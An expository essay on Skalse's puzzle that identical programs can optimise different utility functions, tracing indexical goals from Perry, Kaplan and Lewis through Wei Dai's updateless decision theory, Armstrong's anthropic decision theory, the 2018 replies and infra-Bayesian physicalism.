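# Joar Skalse's puzzle: identical source code, different utility functions

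## The question, and the 2010 view that preferences are in the source code

Joar Skalse argued in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* that a pair of agents can run exactly the same program and still pursue different goals. His example was two copies of a resource-gathering agent in one shared environment. The short post appeared on 10 July 2018 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for decision theory and AI safety. If he is right, someone could understand every line of an agent's code and still not know which outcomes the agent will try to bring about. In 2010, commenters on LessWrong had assumed the opposite, that an agent's preferences are in its source code.

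### Two robots and ten batteries

Two robots, Left and Right, are in a yard with ten loose batteries. Both run the same program, which makes a robot pick up batteries and drop them into the bin on its own back.

The source code is only that program. It doesn't include the robot's location, what its camera sees, or which arm and bin the program controls. Skalse did not define the term, saying only that he meant by it what everyone else means, but the puzzle depends on this boundary. Counting a robot's location as part of its code can remove the puzzle, but then any two machines have different programs.

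Left and Right are copies, meaning running agents with the same source code. A world state is a complete description of how things are that doesn't indicate which agent is "me". Two numbers are enough to describe the yard, the batteries in Left's bin and the batteries in Right's, so (7, 3) is the state in which Left has seven and Right has three. Skalse uses "utility function" to mean a function from possible world states to real numbers. One such function adds the two numbers and gives 10 to both (7, 3) and (3, 7). Another returns only the first number, so it gives them 7 and 3 respectively. In his sense, an agent optimises a utility function when it pushes its environment towards states with higher values. He conceded that this definition is somewhat ambiguous and did not clarify it further.

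When the robots run, Left's activity tends to raise the first number and Right's tends to raise the second. When only one battery remains, both robots go for it and collide. They cannot be optimising the sum of the two numbers, because the sum is the same whichever robot gets the last battery. Their programs are identical, so the difference has to come from the phrase "its own back", which refers to one bin when Left runs the program and another when Right does. Philosophers of language developed most of the tools for analysing such phrases in the 1970s, with people in mind.

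### What "I" picks out

The standard example comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. He asks what changed in his beliefs at that moment. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and only this explains why he stopped and straightened the sack.

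"I" is an indexical, as are "here" and "now". What an indexical refers to depends on the word's meaning and on facts about the utterance, such as who is speaking, where and when (Perry 1997, *Indexicals and Demonstratives*).

Perry argues that replacing "I" with a name or a description loses part of the explanation of why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes that he is John Perry, which brings the "I" back. "The only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, and may not even describe him, if he has forgotten that he shaved. Nor is it enough for the belief to be about the man himself, however he thinks of him. Suppose Perry sees his reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle, doesn't recognize himself, and thinks, "He is making a mess." That belief is about Perry and it is true, but it would make him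 push his cart faster rather than stop.

His own solution distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in that state. All good-hearted shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a belief state, which leads each of them to look in a cart. But each believes that a different person is making a mess, and they look in different carts. Left and Right are in much the same position.

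Perry credits the idea to a distinction of David Kaplan's, which is easier to apply to programs than Perry's own version. In *Demonstratives* (1977), Kaplan gives a word like "I" two kinds of meaning, character and content. The character of "I" is the rule, shared by all speakers of English, that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Its content is what it contributes on a particular occasion, which is the person it refers to. Kaplan represents character as a function from contexts to contents, so the same rule gives a different content when the speaker changes.

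To show that this happens even between speakers who are alike inside, Kaplan, writing in 1977, imagines experimenters who raise identical twins, Castor and Pollux, under qualitatively identical conditions and correct their brains whenever they begin to drift apart. Each twin sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Only Castor is right, so the twins believe different things even though they are in the same cognitive state. Kaplan thinks some disagreement of this kind is almost inevitable between any two people whose cognitive states match. The twins resemble two copies of a program, though Kaplan's example concerns belief and the puzzle concerns goals. In the yard example, the instruction to fill "my bin" likewise has one character but two contents.

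Some philosophers don't accept that indexicals are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) to show that "the entire topic is an illusion", a phrase quoted by a defender of Perry in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. Perry argues in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are, at least in the sense he intended in 1979. They disagree about whether indexicals play an indispensable role in thought and action. The robot puzzle doesn't depend on the answer, because the robots will come into conflict over the last battery either way.

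### Goals with a "me" in them

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) extended the point from belief to desire, and from there to decision theory. Lewis imagines two gods who inhabit one world and know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so even a complete description of their world leaves out something they could know.

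Lewis then applies the same case to desire. Both gods think their world is very good and want no other, but neither much cares which god he is. Suppose one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain. He would then want something more than before, namely to have a particular position in the world. This desire adds no proposition to those he wants to be true, because he already wanted all the true ones to be true.

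Lewis writes this down using an idea from W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat that wants to get onto a roof, away from a dog. Some possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. Whether the cat wants or fears that world depends on which cat it is. Quine therefore suggested pairing each world with a designated point, which for a cat would be the centre of gravity of its pineal gland. Lewis notes that one could instead designate an inhabitant, which avoids trouble if two cats could ever occupy the same place. Either kind of pair is called a centred world.

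Ordinary choices also require such pairs. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Lewis borrows from Perry, is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is one of two amnesiacs, one in the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other in the stacks of Widener, where it is up. A world in which both men go down is good for the one at Stanford and bad for the one in Widener, so Lingens cannot use a single number for that world to decide which way to go. Lewis assigns the numbers to centred worlds instead, and says that this changes very little else in decision theory.

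An indexical goal is a goal whose statement contains an indexical, such as "me" in "gain resources for me". A centred utility function V(w, i) takes a world state w and a position i in it (which agent is "me") and returns a number. For the robots, V((7, 3), Left) = 7 and V((7, 3), Right) = 3.

With the position fixed at Left, V is a function of the world state alone, which makes it a utility function in Skalse's sense. Fixing the position at Right gives another utility function. The two differ by more than scale, because Left's ranks (7, 3) above (3, 7) and Right's ranks them the other way round. The copies share V but have different utility functions because their positions differ. If the program instead made each robot fill the nearest bin for the sake of the total, V would give the same number for every i in a given world state, and the two functions would be identical.

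### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 Wei Dai posted "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)" on LessWrong. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the bug was that agents following the first version sometimes fail to coordinate. Dai's example was a game for two identical agents who receive different inputs and do well only if they choose different outputs. He later described their preferences as the same and non-indexical. In the terms of the yard, V did not vary with i, so the question of whether two copies might want different things could not come up within the game.

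The view that preferences are in the source code came up incidentally in a 2010 comment thread. One commenter proposed setting aside agents with different preferences, because different source code seemed to make things difficult enough. Another objected to treating these as two problems. They argued that preference is a property of the program, or more exactly one way of reading it, so changing the code also changes the preference, at least to some extent. The first commenter agreed that preferences are in the source code, and added that having different preferences implies having different source code.

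The two then disagreed about whether different programs can have the same preferences. The original commenter thought they could, while differing in how they represent their inputs internally. The objector expected the mapping from programs to preferences to be "essentially" injective, meaning that different programs have different preferences unless they differ only in parts that play no role, reasoning that preference is everything the program does. Neither doubted that each program has exactly one set of preferences. "Different preferences imply different source codes" is logically equivalent to "the same source code implies the same preferences", which Skalse denied in 2018. His denial doesn't depend on whether the mapping is injective.

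The view was natural because a program's output depends on its code and its inputs. A participant in a related discussion asked what else could determine it. Inputs seem to be information about the world, which leaves the code to contain the preferences. If someone rewrites a chess program so that it tries to lose, its goal changes while the board and the opponent stay the same. This is good evidence that goals depend on code, but poor evidence that they depend only on code, because anyone who studies one agent at a time holds the agent's position fixed without noticing, and V with a fixed position looks just like an ordinary utility function.

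The formal models of preference proposed at the time also supported this view. One participant described preference as a fixed program that computes utility, takes no parameters, and does not depend even on the agent. Dai had suggested an ordering over the possible execution histories of all computations, and thought it general enough to represent any conceivable preference, setting aside uncomputable universes. Neither model includes i. If an agent's code contains a preference of this kind, every copy of the agent has the same one, and the 2010 thesis holds. These models cannot represent the preference of the god in Lewis's example who wants to be the one on the tallest mountain.

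A defensible version of the thesis survives the robot example, and Lewis would probably have accepted it. He held that beliefs are "in the head". On his view, the mad Heimson, who thinks he is David Hume and whose head matches Hume's in every relevant way, believes just what Hume believed, but falsely. If desires work the same way, two copies want the same thing, which V describes. This fits the objector's claim that preference is everything the program does.

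The view that preferences are in the source code is hard to reconcile with preferences over outcomes. Almost four years later, the original commenter was no longer sure what they had meant by "preference schemes" and suggested that it was a way of dividing all possible outcomes into classes of equivalent ones and ranking the classes. That is close to Skalse's utility function without the numbers. In the yard example, Left's top class contains only (10, 0) and Right's only (0, 10), yet the same program produces both orderings. The commenter then added that, on further thought, this was not exactly what they had meant either.

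## Selfish copies in decision theory, 2011 to 2014

Humans appear to be at least partly selfish, but the formal models of preference from 2010 could not represent wanting something for oneself in particular. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory was one source of those models, took up the problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). He asked how an agent could be designed to be selfish, because he thought we need to understand selfishness in order to understand human values. He found three possible designs and a problem with each.

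### Deciding before you look

Dai first described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and chooses an output Y. Dai views the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, possibly at many points, so choosing Y determines what happens wherever S receives X. The agent's code contains a list of the programs it cares about and a utility function over their complete runs, and the agent picks the output with the highest expected utility. Two copies with the same input choose the same output, and both evaluate the result with the same utility function, which doesn't mark any one call to S as "me".

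UDT is called "updateless" because the agent does not update its probabilities on what it observes. An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees a coin land tails sets the probability of heads to zero before deciding, while a UDT agent still counts what its policy would have earned on heads. The standard case where this matters is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains you nothing.

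A UDT agent pays. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common theories, refuse, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss, as LessWrong's entry on UDT points out. They therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves before the toss if they can. Dai used the mugging to test whether an agent is reflectively consistent, meaning that it would not choose to change its own values or decision rule even if it could.

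### Dai's three designs

The simplest selfish agent has a utility function that depends only on its own perceptions. Dai's model was AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer could run. One commenter thought this fully explained selfishness, since each of us is connected to one nervous system and feels only its pleasures and pains. Dai replied that he had already listed this explanation and that it led to other problems. The agent fails the mugging test because, after it sees tails, paying can't improve anything it will perceive.

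Another design keeps UDT and writes a detailed description of the agent into its utility function when the agent is created. The function never changes, and the agent passes the test. Dai objected that people can't work this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. Copies also inherit the same description, which has an odd result. If the description fits only the original, both copies will work for the original. If it fits both of them, both will work for both, so in either case two such robots would not fight over the last battery.

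The remaining design has a utility function that changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Two copies would stay allies until one saw a red wall and the other a blue one. This agent sounds more like a person. But when it sees tails, it stops caring about the self who would have seen heads, so it also refuses to pay Omega.

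Dai thought an AI with such changeable values would stop them from changing by turning itself into the kind of agent with a description written in. A human might instead decide that letting observations change his values had been a mistake, and restore his earlier ones. But if he restores the values he had before his first observation, he cares about everyone again and is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know what to conclude, except that selfishness may raise "just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism".

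### A goal that points

One reply to Dai's post questioned whether a selfish agent needs a description of itself. The commenter argued that the goal can point at its owner, because the agent and the individual it values are in the same place. The commenter compared this to a file offset, a number that specifies how far into stored data a program should look. Suppose the number 4,096 leads to an entry in somebody's address book in one computer's memory. If someone copies the number to another computer with different files, it leads to something else. If they move the whole first computer to another room, the number still leads to the address book entry.

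This answers Dai's point about newborns, since a pointer works even if the baby has no knowledge of itself. It also comes very close to Skalse's case, seven years before he posed it. Both machines store the same number, just as the two robots run the same program, but what the number refers to depends on the machine.

The comparison doesn't settle what an agent should do about its pointer when it expects someone to copy it. The agent could look up the referent once and store the answer, which gives it a fixed goal much like that of the agent with the built-in description. Or it could look up the referent again each time, which makes its goal indexical, so its copies will have different goals.

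Dai gave an example of the trouble this causes, in reply to a commenter who doubted that refusing the mugger was a mistake. Someone is about to copy you, and one of the two copies will then choose between (A) 1 unit of pleasure for itself and (B) 2 units for the other copy. Suppose you are an egoist whose utility depends on perceptions. Before the copying, both copies are your future, so A is worth 1 unit to you and B is worth 2 (or ½ and 1, if you think of it as an even chance of waking up as either copy). You therefore want the chooser to pick B. After the copying, the chooser gets 1 unit from A and nothing from B, so it picks A. Dai concluded that the egoist would want to become another kind of agent before the copying.

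It matters that only one copy chooses. If both had the same choice, and each knew the other would decide the same way, even selfish copies would pick B, because each would get 2 units instead of 1.

### The incubator

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, based a theory on this kind of linked choice. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) tells an agent to find all the decisions it can prove will match its own, and then choose as if it controlled all of them. The agent uses the plain odds of the coin that set up the situation, without adjusting them for the fact that it exists.

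One of Armstrong's axioms covers copies with the same knowledge and the same preferences. He remarked that it often fails to apply, because copies are usually assumed to be selfish towards each other and so have different preferences. He treated this as obvious, a year after the LessWrong commenters had agreed that different preferences imply different source code.

His test case uses an incubator, a machine from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it creates one person in Room 1; if tails, it creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look alike. Dai asked how much a selfish person who is told she is in Room 1 should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) gave two prices.

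Before she learns her room, she can consider a commitment to buy the ticket at price x if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certainly there and gains 1 − x. On tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so the commitment costs her x/2 on average. Her expected gain is

½(1 − x) − ½(x/2) = ½ − ¾x,

which is positive for any price below 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she would pay the full x on tails, and the sum becomes

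½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

so she would pay only up to 1/2. The probabilities stay at one half because Room 1 has somebody in it whichever way the coin falls.

In Armstrong's explanation, the news changes her utility as well as her information. Her utility in the tails world used to be the average for the women in the two rooms, and now it is entirely that of the woman in Room 1. In terms of the centred utility function V(w, i), she first averaged over two positions and then fixed i at one of them.

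He added that she might be open to exploitation unless she keeps her commitment. A trader could sell her a binding contract for 60 cents before she learns that she is in Room 1, then buy the ticket back for 55 cents afterward. She would willingly make both trades and lose 5 cents however the coin had landed.

Dai thought the theory gave the wrong answer even without copies. In his example, someone tosses a coin, tells 99 of 100 people off the street how it landed, and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", most people would say that a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth up to 99 cents to you. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Dai argued that the theory's answer is 50 cents if a selfish agent averages over the people who might be "me", meaning those who heard "heads". If they each buy a ticket for x dollars, they gain an average of 1 − x in the heads world and lose x in the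 tails world, with even odds. Such an agent changes its betting odds only when evidence rules out an entire possible world. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, it would never change them.

Armstrong first replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right price, because 99 gain 1 − x on heads and one loses x on tails. Dai pointed out that this was not the average Armstrong had used for the woman in Room 1. Averaged over everyone in the incubator, her price would stay at 2/3. Armstrong then suggested, calling the idea preliminary, that the agent should use the fact that people are much more likely to hear "heads" in the heads world. They agreed to continue in a private chat.

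Dai had the stronger argument. Armstrong's suggestion does bring back the 99 cents, but being in Room 1 is also more likely on heads, where it is certain, than on tails, where its probability is one half. Applying the same correction there gives ½(1 − x) − ¼x, the same sum as before the news. The price therefore stays at 2/3, and the drop that Armstrong was explaining disappears. The women's goals still differ, because the woman in Room 2 gets nothing from a ticket that belongs to the woman in Room 1. Dai had no full solution either. He preferred an approach closer to AIXI, but said he still didn't know how to deal with copying or death.

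### What "selfish" leaves open

In 2014 the argument was about a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Everyone the incubator creates may buy one, without knowing how the coin landed or which room they are in. Armstrong had put a selfish person's limit at £1/2, since at a price of £x she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. A LessWrong user called Beluga argued for £2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014). Beluga imagined that each room has a gnome in it before the toss, who adopts the goal of any human who appears there. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given gnome's room on tails as on heads, so a gnome who sees one should put the probability of tails at 2/3 and advise paying up to £2/3.

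In October 2014 Armstrong accepted a refined version of this argument that didn't use the gnomes. He then showed that a slightly different kind of selfish person could still reach his old answer. In his example, the two possible people are Jack and Roger. Both exist on tails, and on heads the machine creates only one of them. The table shows how much a policy of buying at price x is worth to Jack.

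| Case | Probability | Jack counts only Jack | Jack also counts a perfect copy who exists in his place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | ½ − ¾x | ½ − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two versions of Jack differ only about a world in which Jack never exists but somebody exactly like him does. Armstrong saw no point in arguing over which version is truly selfish. He took "selfish" to be a partial description of a class of utility functions. These functions all agree in ordinary life, where each person has a single line of future selves. Copying creates situations outside the word's ordinary use, and the functions extend to them in different ways. The Jack whose utility function counts a perfect copy would willingly use a teleporter that scans him, builds a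 duplicate elsewhere and destroys the original, while the other Jack might not.

A commenter liked the post but doubted that the choice between extensions is arbitrary. The commenter argued that early humans who agreed that sparrows and crows are birds might have disagreed about whether the first penguin they saw was a bird, and that there could still have been a best answer. This seems right, though nobody in the discussion offered a best answer for selfishness.

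Armstrong also claimed that many non-indexical utility functions are stable under self-modification, while most selfish and indexical ones are not. His example was an agent that follows causal decision theory and values all its own future versions but no other copies. If it expects to be duplicated, it wants the duplicates to cooperate and value each other equally, since both are its future versions. But if each duplicate keeps the agent's original utility function, each values only its own future versions, and the two become rivals. The agent can preserve what it cares about now only by giving its successors indexical values that differ from its own. Dai's egoist was in the same position before it was copied.

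Armstrong thought UDT would avoid the rivalry, as would binding commitments or a utility function that values all copies equally. He supported the claim with examples rather than a proof, and noted one absurd exception. Someone who regards himself at every moment as a new person, of no value to his present self, has no reason to change. He will die soon, but he doesn't count that as a loss. This kind of instability came up again in 2018, in the objection to Skalse that clever copies would merge their goals. The instability is evidence about what selfish agents would turn themselves into if they could, but their goals remain different until they do.

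Dai had stated the difficulty most simply early in 2014. If you copy a UDT agent, both copies give copy 1 the same weight relative to copy 2, but if you copy a typical selfish human, each copy cares more about itself than about the other. He was no longer sure that UDT handles the counterfactual mugging correctly, and thought it was hard to insist on UDT before anyone knew whether selfishness was a mistake. A participant in the same discussion asked how an agent could coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B only about B, since it would have to care more about its successors having that decision rule than about what happens to them.

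## Skalse's argument of July 2018 and the replies to it

On 10 July 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gave everyone at its Summer Fellows Program a day to write AI Alignment Forum posts about any ideas they had been considering. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts, and Skalse's is the third. It has three short paragraphs. Skalse didn't connect it to updateless decision theory or to the earlier work on selfish copies, but some commenters did.

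### The argument, with coins

Skalse defines optimising by the direction in which an agent pushes its environment. The two copies of his resource-gathering agent push their environments towards different states, so he concludes that they optimise different utility functions.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two agents can push towards different states and still share a utility function if the function gives both states the same value. An example with coins shows what would make the argument work.

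Copies A and B are in a room with ten coins. Box 1 belongs to A and box 2 to B, and each copy can reach the floor and both boxes. Write (a, b) for the state with a coins in box 1 and b coins in box 2. The program is "maximise the coins in my box", so the centred utility function is

V((a, b), A) = a and V((a, b), B) = b.

Fixing the position gives each copy its own utility function, U_A(a, b) = a and U_B(a, b) = b, as with the robots and their batteries. These functions rank (7, 3) and (3, 7) in opposite order.

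This derivation starts from the wording of the program, but Skalse's definition is about behaviour. While both copies are running, it can be hard to see which outcome either one is working toward. If A takes a coin out of box 2 every time B takes one out of box 1, the room can stay at (5, 5). Removing one copy makes it easier to see what the other is doing. The table shows the results of removing each copy in turn for three programs, with every run starting from three coins in each box and four on the floor. Under the second program, each copy uses whichever box is nearer.

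| Program | Result with only A | Result with only B | Utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the coins in my box | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | a for A, b for B |
| Maximise all coins in boxes | (7, 3) | (3, 7) | a + b for both |
| Maximise the coins in box 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | a for both |

Under the second program, the copies push towards different states, as Skalse describes, but both raise a + b. Under the first program, the copies undo each other's moves. If all the coins are in box 2, A on its own will move them to box 1, and B on its own will then move them all back. A utility function that both were optimising would have to be both higher and lower at (10, 0) than at (0, 10), which is impossible, so Skalse's conclusion holds for this program.

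Under the third program, B works for A. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* had noted that an agent's utility function over world states can easily include concern for one particular individual, who need not be the agent.

### Where the difference comes from

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, agreed with Skalse. He explained that source code can use concepts such as "me" and "I". A line of code that tells an agent to maximise the resources under its control translates into one utility function for the first agent and a different one for the second. Miles pointed out that this line doesn't map world states to numbers until someone specifies the agent, so it isn't the agent's utility function by itself. In the coin example, the code supplies V, which has no value for (7, 3) without an agent.

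Vaniver, another commenter, imagined two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. They fight over dollars because cloning does not make their "arrows" point at the same wallet. Vaniver thought it sensible to say they have the same source code, but saw no obvious way to create such a conflict without pointers that resolve differently, and so was unsure how far the argument extends.

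Chris van Merwijk thought Skalse's argument extends to almost all possible agents, because a difference in location is enough to give identical agents different utility functions. On his view, two identical worms in different places have different utility functions, even though neither worm refers to itself. He thought an agent would need a very complex and specific model of the world to avoid the effect. The commenter philh replied that, by the post's definitions, such agents would optimise the same utility function and only take different actions.

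Each of them is right about some worms. If the worms crawl towards warmth and there is room for both, neither undoes what the other does, and a single function, the number of warm worms, rises whichever of them moves. If they pull the same scrap of food out of each other's mouths, no single function fits both worms, for the same reason as with the coins. Van Merwijk was therefore right that the code needs no word for "me". A worm's nerves can fill only its own mouth, so that mouth takes the place of a pointer.

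But this doesn't give Vaniver a conflict without pointers. If everything the goal depends on were the same for both copies, V would not vary with position, and U_A and U_B would be the same function. Van Merwijk's point about complexity also has some merit. To run "maximise the coins in box 1", A has to recognize box 1 as the box beside it and B as the box across the room, so both need some kind of map. By contrast, "my box" requires only an arm that drops coins in the usual place.

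Linda Linsefors offered what she called an even simpler example, based on reward learners. These agents use a reward signal to learn which actions to take. Two copies will each optimise their own signal, and the two signals are physically distinct. This assumes that a reward learner aims at the signal itself. If it does, an engineer could connect A's reward channel to a scale under box 1 and B's to a scale under box 2, and the copies would compete. Moving B's wire to the scale under box 1 would then give them the same goal without any change to the code.

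All of this depends on Skalse defining utility over world states. Someone who follows Lewis and assigns utilities to centred worlds will say that A and B have the same utility function, V, and that the title of Skalse's post is false. Both descriptions fit the events in the room, but they are useful for different predictions. If someone moves A to B's place and gives it B's box, A will start to fill box 2, as V predicts and U_A does not. But knowing that two agents share V doesn't help predict whether they will fight over the last coin. Agents that share a utility function over world states, by contrast, have no reason to fight unless they disagree about the facts. Skalse said that the copies optimise different functions "in some sense", and the sense he chose is the one that matters for predicting conflict.

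### Would smart copies merge their goals?

The main objection came from Vladimir Slepnev, who comments as cousin_it. He accepted the argument but thought the situation could only arise if the agents "aren't very smart". A very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before it had observed anything. It would adopt a sum of the selfish utilities of all the copies, each weighted by the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

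If a copy has even odds of being A or B, its new utility function is ½a + ½b. Suppose that if the copies fight, six of the ten coins will be lost and each copy will keep two. A copy that doesn't yet know which one it is can expect two coins from a fight. If both copies adopt the new function, they will box all ten coins without fighting, and the result is worth ½ × 10 = 5 however they divide the coins.

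The weights can greatly change what the copies do. If the program's prior probability of being A is 0.7, the new function is 0.7a + 0.3b, which is highest at (10, 0), so both copies fill box 1 and leave B's box empty. This is a good choice for a program that doesn't know which copy it is, although B would regret it if it still had its old goal. Dai's egoist reasoned this way before it was copied, and the case fits Armstrong's claim that most selfish utility functions are unstable.

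A commenter in another discussion proposed almost the same construction, but with an unweighted sum, and thought that a selfish agent would want to commit to it in many simple worlds. The commenter was more confused about messier worlds, where two agents may decide differently even though neither can define a utility function that distinguishes them.

Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. He granted that the copies might be able to enforce cooperation with very little loss through acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without communicating because each can predict how the other will reason. But he said the same argument applies to any agents with different preferences, not just copies, so we should not expect to find two very intelligent agents with different utility functions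 at all.

Slepnev answered that copies are a much easier case. Agents with identical source code reason identically until they observe something, so they hardly need to trade. Each only has to make its preferences updateless. Nobody could yet formalize acausal trade between agents with different source code. The copies also measure their goals in the same unit, a point he did not make. One coin in box 1 matters to A exactly as much as one coin in box 2 matters to B, which gives the equal weights a clear meaning. A coin collector and a stamp collector would first have to agree on how many stamps are worth a coin.

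Van Merwijk had three more practical doubts. First, the agent may not know that it has copies, in which case its weighted sum has only one term and A goes on filling box 1. Second, the agent may have to observe something before it can change its code, for example because it needs an external device to reprogram itself. If A notices on the way to the device that it is faster than B and can expect eight of the ten coins, an even split no longer looks attractive. Third, many plausible designs would require a large change. Two human sociopaths could not switch to an average of their utility functions without significant changes to their brains. An agent that follows timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, could make the switch, but van Merwijk expected that most future AIs would not follow such a theory. Slepnev replied that he had mostly been talking about idealized UDT agents, not humans.

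After that reply, the objection no longer counts against Skalse's claim, which was only that such a pair of agents is possible. Slepnev's weighted sum requires both U_A and U_B as terms. Agents that adopt it have also rewritten their source code, so they no longer run the program that led to the conflict. The objection does show that such conflicts might be rare among very capable agents that know about their copies and can easily change themselves.

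### Indexical values since 2018

In 2023 Dai published a list of seven problems that made him doubt whether UDT was on the right track. The first was indexical values. He wrote that these values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the difficulty only because its utility function cannot refer to the agent's position. But humans seem to have such values. In another discussion he said that he had not entirely intended UDT to assume non-indexical values, and that it was unclear how to remove the assumption while keeping the attractive properties of updatelessness.

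One commenter asked whether non-indexical values have the same problem in an agent that updates on its observations. They do, since an altruist who updates will refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails, even if all the winnings would have gone to charity. Another commenter thought there might be a consistent kind of indexical value that nobody had found yet, and suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. If A is the original and neither copy can tell which it is, this rule turns "my box" into "box 1".

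A third participant went further than Slepnev had in 2018, imagining an agent that has just woken up and has not yet read its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent could commit to cooperate with every other agent that is ever in the same situation. Under this proposal, the merging argument would apply to intelligent agents in general, as Skalse had suggested it would if it worked. The proposal also has the same problem as the coins and the stamps, because an agent can't add up utilities from different envelopes without a common unit.

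Vanessa Kosoy replied to Dai that her own theory already allows indexical values of a sort. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes an agent that gives itself no special place in its picture of the universe. The agent forms beliefs about which computations the universe runs, and it locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on. Two copies have the same source code, so this method finds both and can't single out one of them as "me". *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an essay critical of one consequence of the theory, adds that the theory doesn't distinguish an experience that happens twice from one that happens once.

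Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent as one whose losses depend only on its own history of actions and observations. If it has several copies, the best-off copy determines the loss. Suppose A and B each watch their own box. Both then have the utility function max(a, b), so their goals don't conflict. Oddly, they would be equally happy with (10, 0) and (0, 10), and would like (5, 5) least of all the ways to divide ten coins between the boxes. Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary, and Kosoy told a reader that a sum could replace the "best-off" rule.

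Kosoy conceded to Dai that these agents are not purely indexical, because coexisting copies value each other symmetrically. But she thought it always sensible to precommit to caring about your copies, and considered not doing so a failure of rationality. She compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, as when someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. A selfish copy disagrees with itself at another place, just as that person disagrees with himself at another time. Kosoy accepted that both kinds of disagreement might accurately describe human psychology, but thought rational agents should be able to resolve them by negotiating internally.

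The comparison works well for an agent that expects someone to copy it, since that agent can commit itself beforehand, as the impatient person can a month ahead. It works less well for two robots that come off a production line and see their own bins as soon as they start running, because neither ever had a moment when it stood to gain from a commitment. Saying that they should act as if they had made one assumes that they should be updateless, and Dai was asking whether agents with indexical values should be.

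Copies can also stop fighting while keeping different goals. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that expands a draft by Kosoy, presents a learning algorithm for repeated games. As Kosoy described it to Dai, each agent first tries for its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demands until the agents reach an outcome they can guarantee together. She expected two very similar agents in a symmetric game to reach an efficient and symmetric outcome. In the coin room, that would be five coins each, though U_A and U_B would still be different functions.

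Dai was not persuaded. He said he tends to be sceptical of new ideas, and he still thought most of the problems on his list were "wide open". Kosoy also acknowledged a difficulty with her theory, the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better the agent must consider it. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy can never make things worse. Yet people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. One explanation Kosoy and Appel considered is that humans are not perfect physicalists, and that a theory of agents like us might need an extra part to predict which of several copies "I" will experience being, which would bring back the position that their theory leaves out.

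Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removed the monotonicity requirement. In the original theory, an agent could never rule out that the universe was running more computations than the agent had identified. Ogren's definition starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than it has to. Such an agent can regard an extra copy of itself as bad, but A and B still cannot have opposed goals. The loss function depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results, and it does not mark any computation as "me", so two copies with the same loss function want the same thing. For these agents, the 2010 view that preferences are in the source code is true by construction.

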